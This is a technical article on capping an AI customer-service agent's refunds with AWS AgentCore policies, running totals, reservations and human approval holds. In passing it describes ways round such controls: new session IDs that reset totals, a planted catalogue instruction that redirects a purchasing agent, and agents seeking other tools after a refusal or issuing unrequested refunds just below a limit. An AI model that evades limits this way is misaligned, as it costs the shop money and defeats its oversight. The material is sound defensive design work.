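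LedgerAgent gets its facts from a ledger, a structured record of what the shop's tools returned for the agent's look-ups. The model does not write these values, so the gate can trust them more than the conversation. But the ledger contains only records the agent has read, and a refund does not appear in it until the agent reads the order again. The ledger is good enough for the original payment method, which does not change, but the gate needs a fresh look-up for *R* because another agent or an employee may have issued a refund since the agent last read the order.

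When an agent pays a supplier, it might invent the account number or copy one from a fraudulent invoice. An example rule from AWS permits a transfer only to an account returned by an earlier balance look-up in the same session. This stops invented account numbers, but it may not stop fraudulent ones, because the agent could look up the fraudster's account first if the tool accepts any account number. A shop should compare the account with its own supplier records, which the agent must not be able to edit.

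### Limits on counts and on model scores

Some limits apply to a count within one action, such as the number of replacement coffee machines in a shipment. Counts are whole numbers with no currency, so they avoid most of the problems with amounts. The exact boundary matters more, however, because "fewer than three" and "up to three" differ by one machine, while "below $500" and "up to $500" differ by only one cent for a refund. A count may also need to be compared with an existing value instead of a fixed number. Reddy and colleagues' airline forbids any change to the number of passengers on a booking, so their check compares the proposed number with the existing one.

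A rule can also set a limit on a score from a model. AWS gives the example of a bank that rejects any dispute filing whose description contains a US Social Security number. A separate service reads the description and returns a confidence score, and the rule blocks the filing if the score is 0.2 or higher. The bank's written policy didn't specify a threshold, so AWS's authoring tool used the default. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a generated rule against violent content that blocks only scores above 0.2, so it would allow a score of exactly 0.2, which the bank's rule would block.

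Such a rule is deterministic only once the score exists. A score of 0.19 will always pass the bank's rule, but the score comes from a model, and a new version of that model may give the same description 0.21. To explain a decision later, the bank would need a record of the score and the model version that produced it.

It is also much harder to judge possible losses from a cut-off of 0.2 than from a limit of $500. If the shop added a fraud score to its refund rules, the model producing the score might read the customer's message, and a clever message could lower the score. The shop could still use the score in a forbid rule to block suspicious refunds below $500. But it should not let a low score raise the limit, because a customer who fooled the model could then get a larger refund.

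## Limits on running totals

With a $500 limit per refund, an agent that issues 1,000 refunds can pay out $500,000 a day, even if the gateway applies the limit correctly every time. Capping each refund at what the customer paid for the order doesn't solve this, because the agent could refund 1,000 genuine orders that nobody had returned.

A running-total limit, such as the shop's $5,000 per day, caps the total value or number of actions within a stated period. The gateway can check a single refund using the request and the order's records, but to enforce a total it needs a reliable record of earlier refunds. It also has to stop two requests that arrive together from using the same remaining allowance.

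### Sums, counts and cool-downs

Suppose the agent asks to refund an amount *a*. If *S* is the sum of the refunds already made in the period and *T* is the limit, the gateway allows the new refund when:

*S* + *a* ≤ *T*

A count limit works the same way but adds one for each refund, whatever its size. After *n* refunds in the period, the gateway allows another if *n* + 1 ≤ *N*, where *N* is the limit. A cool-down sets a minimum time between one action and the next, such as ten minutes between refunds on the same order.

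A shop may want to limit both the total amount and the number of refunds, and to add a cool-down. A $5,000 limit on the total still permits 5,000 refunds of $1, which a limit of 50 refunds would stop. The limit of 50 on its own would permit $25,000 in refunds of $500 each. A cool-down slows an agent stuck in a loop, which gives an employee time to notice.

The period can be a fixed or a sliding window. With a fixed window, the total resets to zero at a set time, such as midnight. A sliding window covers the 24 hours before each request. A fixed window lets the agent refund up to twice the limit in a short time, such as $5,000 at 11:50 p.m. and another $5,000 at 12:10 a.m. A sliding window would block the second $5,000.

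Fixed windows are easier to run, because the gateway stores one number per day and employees know when the allowance returns. With a sliding window, the gateway has to store the time and amount of each refund, and the allowance returns gradually as earlier refunds drop out of the window. If the agent uses all $5,000 between 2 and 3 p.m. on Monday, it can't issue another refund until some of the allowance returns after 2 p.m. on Tuesday.

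A limit on a running total can also stop legitimate work. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested limits on the cost of running the model in 24 agent workflows. Under a fixed cap of $0.10 per session, 13 workflows succeeded. When the software authorised further spending as the agent made progress, 22 did. Using the second method for refunds would be risky for a shop, since an agent that a customer has manipulated may appear to be making good progress.

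### Dogwood and the event history

Cedar decides each request without considering earlier ones, so a rule that adds up refunds has to use Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar. *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* (AWS, August 2026) introduced Dogwood together with rate limits for the gateway. AWS uses the term "temporal policies" for rules that refer to earlier actions.

AgentCore keeps a history of events for each session, which is one continuous run of an agent. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* defines three kinds of event:

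| Event | When AgentCore records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | When it authorises a call | The call's arguments |
| `response` | When the tool finishes successfully | The arguments and the tool's results |
| `error` | When it denies a call, or the tool returns an error | The call's arguments |

A rule searches this history with a few operators. `formerly within` tests whether a matching event occurred in a given period. `since within` tests whether a condition has held since some earlier event, such as "no refund has gone through since the last approval". `count` and `sum` add up the matching events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the software works out the answer from the history and passes it to Cedar as one more fact about the request. Cedar then makes the decision as usual. AWS's tools for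 formally analysing Cedar rules do not cover these conditions.

The shop's daily total, adapted from AWS's example of a cumulative budget, would look like this:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  exists (refunded: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (pos: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
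        AgentCore::Action::"Payments___process_refund"::request{
          eventResource: resource,
          input.amount_cents: cents
        } && tp(pos)))) == refunded
    && refunded > 500000
};
```

The parts work as follows:

- The `forbid` block covers every refund through the shop's gateway. The shop still needs its permit rule for refunds up to $500.
- `when temporal` introduces a condition on the session's history.
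- `exists (refunded: Long)` gives the name `refunded` to a whole number that the next lines calculate.
- `sum cents for (cents: Long), (pos: Timepoint)` adds up the amounts, each with its position in the history. The position is presumably there so that two refunds of $400 count as two refunds and not as one repeated value.
- `formerly within 24h` selects events from the past 24 hours.
- The next lines pick out refund requests at this gateway and read the amount from each.
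- `refunded > 500000` applies the ban when the sum is above 500,000 cents, or $5,000.

The sum includes the request that AgentCore is evaluating. Ten refunds of $500 would therefore pass, because they total exactly $5,000, and an eleventh would fail. AWS's own example uses `>=` with a limit of 3,000, so it rejects a third transfer of 1,000, which brings the total to exactly 3,000.

As with the limit on single refunds, a shop that sells abroad needs to keep a separate total for each currency or convert amounts at a recorded rate. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, the window cannot be longer than 24 hours, so a running total cannot enforce a weekly or monthly limit. The window also always slides, and AWS says that a limit that resets at a calendar boundary needs a different control. InfoQ reports that windows tied to clock time are on Dogwood's roadmap.

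A rule can easily total the wrong quantity. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes a banking agent that may not trade more than $60,000 in one session. The printed rule sums a cost field from requests for market prices, not from trades, so trades would never count toward the total. The rule is also one of several permit rules for the same trading tool. In Cedar, one matching permit is enough, so another one could allow a trade above $60,000 because the agent had recently looked up a price. A cap written as a forbid rule avoids this second problem.

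### Requests that arrive together

An agent can make several tool calls at once, and several agents may be working at the same time. In AWS's example, as InfoQ retells it, three $2,000 transfers arrive together under a $5,000 cap, and the gateway decides on each one before the others have finished.

A rule that sums `response` events counts only completed transfers. Such a rule has to add the current amount itself, because a request that is still awaiting a decision has no response. The total comes to $2,000 for each transfer, and the gateway allows all three. A rule that sums `request` events counts each transfer as soon as the gateway authorises it:

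| Transfer | Completed transfers plus this one | Decision | Requests including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $2,000 | Allow | $2,000 | Allow |
| Second | $2,000 | Allow | $4,000 | Allow |
| Third | $2,000 | Allow | $6,000 | Refuse |

The first rule lets $6,000 leave the account, and the second lets $4,000 leave. The rules would produce the same decisions if each transfer finished before the next began, so a test that sends transfers one at a time would miss the fault.

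Summing requests works only if the gateway decides on them one at a time. If it checked all three against an empty history and recorded them afterwards, the total would be $2,000 each time, as before. AgentCore avoids this by allowing only one authorization request at a time in each session.

AWS's sample cool-down has a similar gap. It forbids a transfer if another one *completed* within the last minute, so two simultaneous transfers would both pass. AWS matches on completed transfers because a `formerly` condition on requests would match the current request and block every transfer. A shop could get round this by counting requests and forbidding a refund when the past minute contains more than one, including the current one. The first refund would then pass and the second would be blocked.

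### Whether refused requests count

Suppose the agent has refunded $4,800 today and asks for another $400. The gateway refuses because the total would be $5,200, which is over the limit. If the refused request stays in the total, the gateway will also refuse a later refund of $100, even though the shop has paid out only $4,800.

AWS's documentation is inconsistent about whether a denied refund counts towards a running total. In its guide to turning written rules into Dogwood, AWS says that a sum of `request` events covers every attempt, including refunds that are denied or fail. According to the reference documentation, however, AgentCore records a `request` event for each authorised request and an `error` event for each denied one. Because a condition matches only the kind of event it names, a sum of `request` events would leave out denied refunds under that definition.

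The reference documentation is the better guide because it defines the events, but a shop can settle the question with a short test. It would set a temporary limit of $1,000 on the total and send refunds of $400, $400, $300 and $200. The third should fail because it would bring the total to $1,100. The fourth brings the total to exactly $1,000 if the refused refund does not count, and to $1,300 if it does.

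If the gateway allows a refund but the payment system rejects it, the amount stays in the sum until it leaves the window, because AgentCore has already recorded the request. Several failed payments could therefore use up the day's allowance. Subtracting the `error` events to correct for this would be dangerous, because they also include refunds that the gateway denied and never added to the sum. An agent could then make room for more refunds by requesting ones that the gateway was sure to deny.

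### A total that covers one session

AWS warns that a caller can restart a running total by supplying a new session ID, which starts with an empty history. It therefore describes its limit on the number of calls as "not a security control against a determined caller".

In the shop, the caller is the orchestrator. The model normally has no influence over the session ID, but a customer may have some. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* recommends a new ID for each conversation. A customer who closes the chat and opens another would then get a new $5,000 limit, and ten customers chatting at once would have ten separate limits. The rule above is therefore a limit of $5,000 per conversation, despite its 24-hour window.

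For daily budgets, AWS suggests using the same session ID for a given user in every conversation. This produces a reasonable daily limit per customer, as long as the orchestrator derives the ID from the customer's login. The shop could also try using one ID for all its refunds, but AgentCore identifies a session by both its ID and the caller's authenticated identity. The refunds would therefore share one history only if the login token identifies the support agent. If it identifies the customer, each customer would still have a separate history.

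AWS advises against sharing one session ID among all users. A session can handle only one authorization request at a time, so every refund would have to wait its turn. Any per-customer limits that count a session's calls would also mix everyone's calls together. In its guide to written rules, AWS says that Dogwood cannot enforce a limit such as ten transfers a day across all of a customer's concurrent sessions.

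A total also restarts when the shop adds or changes a temporal policy, because AgentCore ends the active sessions and their replacements start from zero. If a manager lowers the limit at 3 p.m. because refunds look too high, the morning's refunds no longer count toward the total. The reference documentation says that a request without a session ID fails when the policy engine contains a temporal policy, but AWS's banking walkthrough says that the gateway generates a new ID. If the walkthrough is right, leaving out the ID is enough to escape the total, so the shop should send one such request and check that it fails.

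### Whose total it is

For a limit that holds across conversations, the gateway needs to attach each refund to something that the agent and the customer cannot replace. This is the total's key. AWS makes a related point about written rules: "no more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by one caller or three against one account. A shop can choose among several keys:

| Key | What the total limits | How someone could get round it |
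|---|---|---|
| Order | Repeated refunds on one purchase | Claim on other orders |
| Customer | Claims by one customer across many chats | Open more accounts |
| Payment card | Claims from several accounts that share a card | Use more cards |
| Agent identity | Losses from one faulty or manipulated agent | Reach a second agent |
| Whole shop | All refunds by agents | Use a payment route outside the gateway |

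The shop has to determine these identities itself. It issues the agent's credentials and can look up the customer and the card in the order's record. If the model supplied the customer number as an argument, it could write a different number each time, and each refund would count toward a new total. The model does supply the order number, but changing it is less useful when the payment system always refunds the card used for that order.

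A shop-wide limit is the only one of these that caps the overall loss, but it also lets one dishonest customer use up the $5,000 by mid-morning and block refunds for everyone else. Adding a smaller limit for each customer, say $1,000 a day, would make this harder. The gateway would then check both limits for every refund.

### Reserving the amount before paying

A shop that wants such totals needs its own record of them, in a database that every gateway process uses and no agent can edit. The shop could keep this record in a small service between AgentCore and the payment system, which would receive only the refunds that AgentCore's rules had allowed. The general procedure resembles the way a hotel places a hold on a guest's card:

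1. Give the refund a permanent ID.
2. Check the total and reserve the amount in a single step.
3. Send the refund to the payment system, with the ID attached.
4. If the payment succeeds, commit the reservation, which means marking it as paid.
5. If the payment definitely fails, release the reservation and return the amount to the allowance.
6. If the result is unknown, keep the reservation until somebody or something finds out.

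The second step has to be atomic, meaning that no other request can change the total between the check and the reservation. Many databases can do this with one command. For a $400 refund under the shop's $5,000 total, it might be:

```
UPDATE daily_totals
SET used_cents = used_cents + 40000
WHERE day = '2026-10-07'
  AND used_cents + 40000 <= 500000;
```

The database adds $400 only if the new total stays within the limit. If two refunds arrive together, the second waits for the first and then uses the updated total. If the database changed one row, the service has reserved the money, and if it changed none, the service must refuse the refund. The count is also zero if the shop forgets to create a row for the day, so the service blocks refunds instead of allowing them without a limit.

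The service should save the refund's ID, amount and status in the same database transaction that updates the shop's total, so that either all the changes take effect or none do. If the refund also counts towards a customer's total, the transaction should update that too. Otherwise, a refund that passed the shop's limit but failed the customer's would leave $400 reserved against the shop's limit even though the refund was refused.

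`used_cents` includes both reserved and paid amounts, so committing a refund leaves the total unchanged, while releasing one subtracts its amount. If the payment system pays less than the reserved amount, the service releases the difference. AgentCore makes a similar correction when enforcing its limits on model use, which it counts in tokens, the units of text by which suppliers charge. According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026), the gateway corrects its count once the supplier reports how many tokens a call used.

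The hardest case is a timeout. The service sends the $400 refund to the payment system and gets no reply for 30 seconds. The payment system may have failed before it paid, or it may have paid and then failed to reply. If the service releases the reservation and the agent tries again, the customer could receive $800 while the total shows $400.

An idempotency key lets the service safely repeat a payment request after a timeout. The key is a label that the service attaches to the request, here the refund's permanent ID. The payment system stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system returns the first result and does not pay again.

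This protection fails if the service creates a new label for every tool call, because an agent that calls `process_refund` again after a timeout will trigger a second payment. The shop should tie the label to the customer's claim, so that both calls carry the same one. The order number and the amount are not enough to identify a claim, because a customer who returns two $40 kettles from one order on different days is owed two refunds of $40. The label also has to keep its original amount, so if the agent asks for $400 and then $450 under the same label, the service should return an error.

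Some payment systems do not accept such labels, and others delete them after a time. The service then has to look for the refund in the payment system's records before it tries again, and pass the case to an employee if the records are unclear. The amount stays reserved in the meantime, which reduces the allowance for other customers. A program that checks unresolved refunds every few minutes is safer than automatically releasing reservations after an hour, because the delay is not evidence that the payment failed.

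The same rule covers a crash. If the service stops after reserving the money but before receiving a result, it will find an unresolved reservation in its records when it restarts and can investigate. If it paid first and updated the total afterwards, a crash between the two steps would leave a refund missing from the total.

### Knight Capital's unenforced limit

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had a limit on a running total in 2012, but its software did not stop trading when the total exceeded the limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the incident in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

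Knight was updating the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and on the morning of 1 August 2012 an old function on that server began to run. The function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. While processing 212 small customer orders, the program made more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of 74 others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

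The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a limit on single orders would probably not have helped. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the internal account where the unwanted trades collected, but had not connected the limit to any automatic control on its orders. Employees followed the firm's positions on a screen that did not display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. While looking for the cause, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which made the problem worse.

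SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, already required more than this. A broker with direct access to an exchange must set credit or capital limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and its systems must reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also check the price and size of orders, singly or over a short period, and check for duplicates. It must generally have direct and exclusive control over these limits and checks. The SEC found that Knight had violated the rule, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

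## Choosing the number

Choosing a refund limit means weighing the cost of employees' checks against the money those checks save. If the shop lowered its limit from $500 to $50, employees would catch more wrong refunds but spend most of their time approving correct ones. A short calculation gives the amount at which checking a single refund saves as much as it costs.

### The break-even limit

The calculation needs four estimates:

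- *c*, the cost of one review, which is mostly an employee's time
- *p*, the chance that the agent's decision is wrong
- *s*, the share of the amount that the shop loses when the decision is wrong
- *d*, the share of wrong decisions that a reviewer catches

If nobody reviews a refund of amount *A*, the shop loses *p* × *s* × *A* on average. A reviewer prevents the share *d* of that loss, so a review pays for itself when:

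*d* × *p* × *s* × *A* > *c*

Dividing both sides by *d* × *p* × *s* gives the break-even limit:

*L* = *c* / (*d* × *p* × *s*)

Suppose a review costs $4, which is eight minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. The agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, the shop loses the full amount each time, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors. The limit is then 4 / (0.8 × 0.02 × 1), or $250. A review of the $1,200 coffee machine would save $19.20 on average, while a review of a $60 kettle would save 96 cents.

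| Case | *c* | *p* | *s* | *d* | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $4 | 2% | 1 | 0.8 | $250 |
| The agent makes fewer errors | $4 | 0.5% | 1 | 0.8 | $1,000 |
| The reviewer catches fewer errors | $4 | 2% | 1 | 0.4 | $500 |
| The shop recovers half of each wrong refund | $4 | 2% | 0.5 | 0.8 | $500 |

If the reviewer is less thorough, the limit goes up because each review is worth less. The refunds are no safer, and the shop loses more on every refund above $250. The shop should try to improve its reviews before it accepts the higher limit.

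The formula can also be used in reverse to test someone else's limit. Firms seem to keep their agents' limits private, perhaps because a published limit would show customers how much they can claim without a check. *How AI Agents Handle Refunds and Returns*, a guide from the vendor Simba Voice, suggests starting at $50 for ordinary returns and $100 for shipping problems that are clearly the company's fault. With the shop's other figures, a $50 limit makes sense only if the agent gets 10% of refunds wrong, and a $100 limit only if it gets 5% wrong. The higher limit also requires a trustworthy record of the shipping problem, because otherwise customers could get it by falsely blaming the courier.

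The shop will have to estimate *p* and *d* itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) notes that nobody has measured the harm per unreviewed action for agents in live use. To estimate *p*, employees can check a random sample of refunds, including small ones that would normally pass without review. To estimate *d*, the shop can add requests it knows to be wrong to the review queue and count how many the reviewers catch, a test that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends.

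### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the shop can always buy another review for $4. An employee who spends eight minutes on each refund can review 60 in an eight-hour day. If 90 refunds a day exceed the $250 limit, 30 of them will wait. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists three responses to such an overload: add reviewers, slow the agents down or pause the less important ones. The shop could also raise its limit until only the 60 largest refunds need review, since reviewing a larger refund saves more. If that limit is $400, reviewing the smallest of these refunds saves $6.40 and costs $4, so another reviewer would probably be worth hiring.

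Reviews also cost customers something. They have to wait, and a reviewer may refuse a refund that the shop owes. Let *k* be the cost of the delay, *f* the share of correct refunds that reviewers wrongly refuse, and *g* the cost of each wrongful refusal. The limit becomes:

*L* = (*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *g*) / (*d* × *p* × *s*)

If *k* is $1, *f* is 2% and *g* is $50 in lost future business, the limit rises from $250 to about $374. The money the shop keeps by refusing a valid claim does not count as a saving, because the shop owes it to the customer.

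Wrongful refusals can also fall mostly on one group of customers. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, simulated a fraud check in which turning away an honest customer cost one-tenth as much as missing a fraud. After simulated retraining, the check wrongly refused 25% of the honest customers in one group, up from 11%. The overall refusal rate stayed the same and losses to fraud barely changed. The data were artificial, but a shop that tracked only overall figures would miss this kind of change.

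The error rate may also vary with the amount. Suppose the agent gets 0.5% of refunds wrong up to $300 and 4% above that, perhaps because dishonest customers aim for expensive goods. If one refund in seven is above $300, the average error rate is 1%, and the formula gives a limit of $500. The shop would then skip reviews of refunds between $300 and $500 that would have saved $9.60 to $16 each. With separate error rates, it would set the limit at $300.

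The limit can change the amounts people request. In human organisations, amounts tend to bunch just below an approval threshold, because people split or trim their requests to avoid needing approval. Agents can do something similar, as in a simulation from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) that produced nine unrequested $500 refunds. The error rate just below the limit may therefore be well above average. If the shop sees many more refunds between $450 and $500 than between $400 and $450, it should check a sample from the higher range.

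### Errors that repeat

The formula treats each refund as a separate risk, but an agent can make the same mistake in every case. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A seller's catalogue page contains a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order is for the full 50,000 rupees, the firm overpays by about 333,000 rupees in total, although no order exceeds the limit.

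Their model of review costs allows for such repetition. If a share *a* of actions runs without review, the expected cost per action is:

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *h* *a*(1 + *βa*)

Here *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. When *β* is zero, the model gives the same answer as the break-even formula with a perfect reviewer: review every action whose expected harm exceeds *c*, and none of the others. When errors spread, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is:

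*a* = (*c* − *h*) / (2*βh*)

This applies when the result lies between 0 and 1. The book uses a *β* of 1.5 in its illustrations. At the shop's 2% error rate, a $60 refund has an expected harm of $1.20, and with this *β* the shop should leave 78% of such refunds unreviewed. For $160 refunds, the share falls to 8%. The break-even formula with a perfect reviewer gives a limit of $200, so under that rule the shop would review neither size of refund. *β* is a guess, so the exact percentages mean little, but the model supports checking some small refunds at random. If employees check 22% of them and the same mistake affects every one, there is about an 8% chance that ten in a row will pass without a check.

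The model still minimises an average, which may not reflect the risk of a ruinous day. Suppose the agent issues 1,000 refunds of $250 a day and gets 2% of them wrong on average. If the errors are unrelated, the shop loses about $5,000 every day. If a fault instead makes every refund wrong on one day in fifty and none wrong on the others, the average loss is still $5,000 a day and the break-even limit is $250 as before, but the shop loses $250,000 on the bad day.

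The shop therefore also needs a worst-case budget, the most it is prepared to lose before somebody notices a fault. If it can absorb a loss of $15,000 and an employee checks the refund records every three days, a shop-wide limit of $5,000 on each day's running total keeps it within that budget. A shop that normally pays $20,000 a day in genuine refunds could not work under this limit, so it would have to check its records more often or accept a larger possible loss.

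*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a more general reason for such a budget. It calculates expected harm by multiplying the chance of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius" (how far the harm spreads). Its main result for a single agent is that when harm is irreversible, catching harmful actions and being able to undo them cannot replace prevention. A daily total is a form of prevention because the agent cannot spend beyond it, whatever causes its errors.

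Aldridge and Krawciw also pair a limit on single actions with a limit on the rolling total. When an agent exceeds the total limit, it cannot take any action alone until somebody has reviewed the case. They advise firms to monitor the total across every agent built on the same model, because one update from the supplier could change all of them at once. Two agents with limits of $5,000 each could both fail on the same day, so the shop should count them as a $10,000 risk.

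Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, borrows the idea of a reserve from insurance. For each risky action, the gateway charges the reserve a cautious estimate of the possible loss, and it stops allowing such actions when the reserve cannot cover the charge. The cap that separates small payments from large ones stays fixed however much of the reserve remains, so a firm with a large reserve cannot treat large refunds as small. But payments up to the cap carry no charge, so the shop would still need its running total.

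### Limits by class of action

A $500 store credit can be much less risky than a $500 transfer, because the shop can cancel the credit if it is unspent but may never recover a transfer to a fraudster's account. In the formula, *s* is small for the credit and close to 1 for the transfer, so the credit can have a higher limit.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far somebody can undo them:

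| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing has changed | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a saved earlier state that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step puts things right at a limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person or outside process has to help, or the effort has no clear limit | Ask every time |
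| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the result | Never act alone |

A numeric limit fits most naturally in R2, where it serves as the pre-approved budget. Without one, approval requests add up. When Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded agent runs that contained no attack, their software would have asked for approval 1,904 times. At $4 per review, those requests would cost about $6.30 per run.

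Assigning a tool to a class takes judgement. When one of the paper's authors reviewed a sample of tools with help from an AI system, 75 of his 148 ratings matched the project's draft list. He put 67 tools in a higher class and six in a lower one. A card refund is also hard to classify, because it belongs in R2 if the shop can reliably reclaim the money and in R3 if the shop has to pursue the customer for it.

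Chen's scheme has seven classes of action and a fixed fallback for each risky one. Look-ups, additions to records and payments up to the cap go ahead. A payment above the cap becomes a draft for a person to approve, and an irreversible deletion becomes a log entry describing the proposal. Anything that commits an outside party goes to a person regardless of the amount.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a tier between acting alone and asking first. The software notifies a person, who has a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. The shop could use this for refunds between $250 and $500, but an employee who is away from the screen would approve them by default.

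Most of the criteria in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automation in software security, have counterparts in the break-even formula. Severity and reversibility affect the loss, exposure to attackers raises the chance of error, and an independent check makes errors easier to catch. The remaining criterion, urgency, is not in the formula. If an action cannot wait for review, the firm has to automate it or give it up.

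Some rules apply regardless of the amount. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that the law may require a person to make certain decisions, whatever a review costs. *Think Before You Act* (2026) sets a $10,000 approval threshold for a supply-chain agent's orders, but requires review of every change of supplier during a disruption. It also requires human confirmation for all purchase orders because they are irreversible, so the $10,000 threshold has little effect unless "approval" means something stricter than "confirmation".

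### Who may change the limit

An employee who raises the refund limit to $1,200 changes every later case, rather than making one exception by approving a single $1,200 refund. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) treats these as separate powers, so a firm can give them to different people. Aldridge and Krawciw also recommend that the team running the agent not be the sole owner of its limit. If managers judge that team by how quickly it closes complaints, it has a reason to prefer a high limit.

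Several proposals make limits easier to lower than to raise. *ARC-2* (2026), a scheme for supervising AI systems after launch, automatically reduces a system's authority when its performance shows signs of worsening, but requires a person to confirm any increase. It argues that a firm can recover from an unnecessary restriction but perhaps not from the harm that excess authority causes. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) likewise suggests applying restrictions agreed in advance at once, with a review afterwards, and requiring new evidence and independent approval to lift them. However, lowering a refund limit sends more work to the reviewers and makes more customers wait.

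The shop can let software adjust the limit up to a fixed ceiling. If the owner sets a ceiling of $1,000, the software can move the working limit anywhere below that, but only the owner can raise it above $1,000. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026), good evidence can widen an agent's authority only up to a ceiling the user has already approved. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to trading agents.

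Controls on changes should cover new rules as well as edits to the number. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, approves a payment if any one policy permits it, so a new policy can raise the effective limit without changing the old figure. New permit rules in Cedar can do the same. *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent broader permissions.

People disagree about what should justify raising a limit. Payments executives in PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* want evidence of good performance before they give software more authority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn its thresholds from a user's past approvals. That may be fine for web searches, but an employee who approved every refund without reading it would steadily raise the refund limit.

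*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that busy reviewers may approve familiar requests quickly, so a firm should also track how often it later has to reverse an approved action. Under its approach, each class of action has a separate record, and success in one class does not count towards another, so thousands of correct kettle refunds would not justify a higher limit for coffee machine refunds.

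Large refunds may be too rare to provide the evidence for a higher limit. To raise its limit from $250 to $1,000, the shop would need to know that the agent gets at most about 0.5% of refunds in that range wrong. For 95% confidence, it would need about 600 such refunds in a row without an error, which would take nearly four years at three a week. Even then, its reviewers might have missed some errors.

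## What happens to a request above the limit

The customer with the coffee machine has asked for a $1,200 refund, and the agent may refund only $500 without approval. The gateway can refuse the request, hold it for a person to review, or refuse it and send the agent a smaller amount that would pass.

Refusal suits requests that no employee would approve, such as a refund larger than the price of the order. It works poorly for the coffee machine refund, because the shop may well owe the money and the customer would have to start again with an employee. The agent may also keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners give permissions to agents, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If `process_refund` fails, the agent might try store credit or a discount code, so the shop needs limits on those tools too.

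A hold costs the shop a review and makes the customer wait, but a valid claim can still succeed.

A smaller refund works when the customer would accept less. For example, if only the water tank is cracked, the agent could offer $150 towards a new one. If the customer accepts, the agent sends a new request for $150, and the gateway checks it from the beginning.

### Why the gateway should not reduce the amount itself

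The gateway could also change 1200 to 500 and forward the call. This would be wrong whether or not the claim is genuine. If the shop owes the full price, the customer would be $700 short, and if the claim is false, the shop would lose $500 that a reviewer might have saved. Dishonest customers would also learn to inflate their claims, since any request above the limit would get them $500 without approval.

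The agent might not notice the change and could tell the customer that $1,200 is on its way. The shop's records would contain a refund that neither the agent nor an employee had chosen. It is safer for the gateway to return the limit and let the agent decide what to propose next.

### A hold, step by step

Arcjet's *How to Add Human Review and Approval Gates to AI Agent Actions*, a vendor's guide, divides an approval gate into a check, a hold that stores the intended action, and a way to resolve it. For a refund, the full procedure could run as follows:

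1. The gateway stores the exact request, the rule that stopped it and an expiry time.
2. It gives the agent a reference number and tells it that the request is waiting.
3. A reviewer compares the agent's account with the shop's records.
4. The gateway records the decision.
5. If the reviewer approves, the gateway checks the rules and the order again.
6. It sends the stored request to the payment system once.
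7. It tells the agent what happened.

The gateway has to store the call itself, not a summary, because the model might change the amount if it rewrote the call after approval. The message in the second step matters because, as Arcjet points out, customers mistake a silent delay for a fault and contact support.

For the coffee machine, the reviewer's screen might look like this:

| | The agent's account | The shop's records |
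|---|---|---|
| Price paid | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Earlier refunds | None mentioned | $0 |
| Reason | Arrived broken | Delivered on Monday, no photo of damage |
| Approval | A manager agreed by phone | No approval on file |

The right-hand column must come from systems that the agent cannot edit. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such facts help. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an agent. Half the requests broke the user's instructions, sometimes in a way that only the agent's earlier steps revealed. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

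| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

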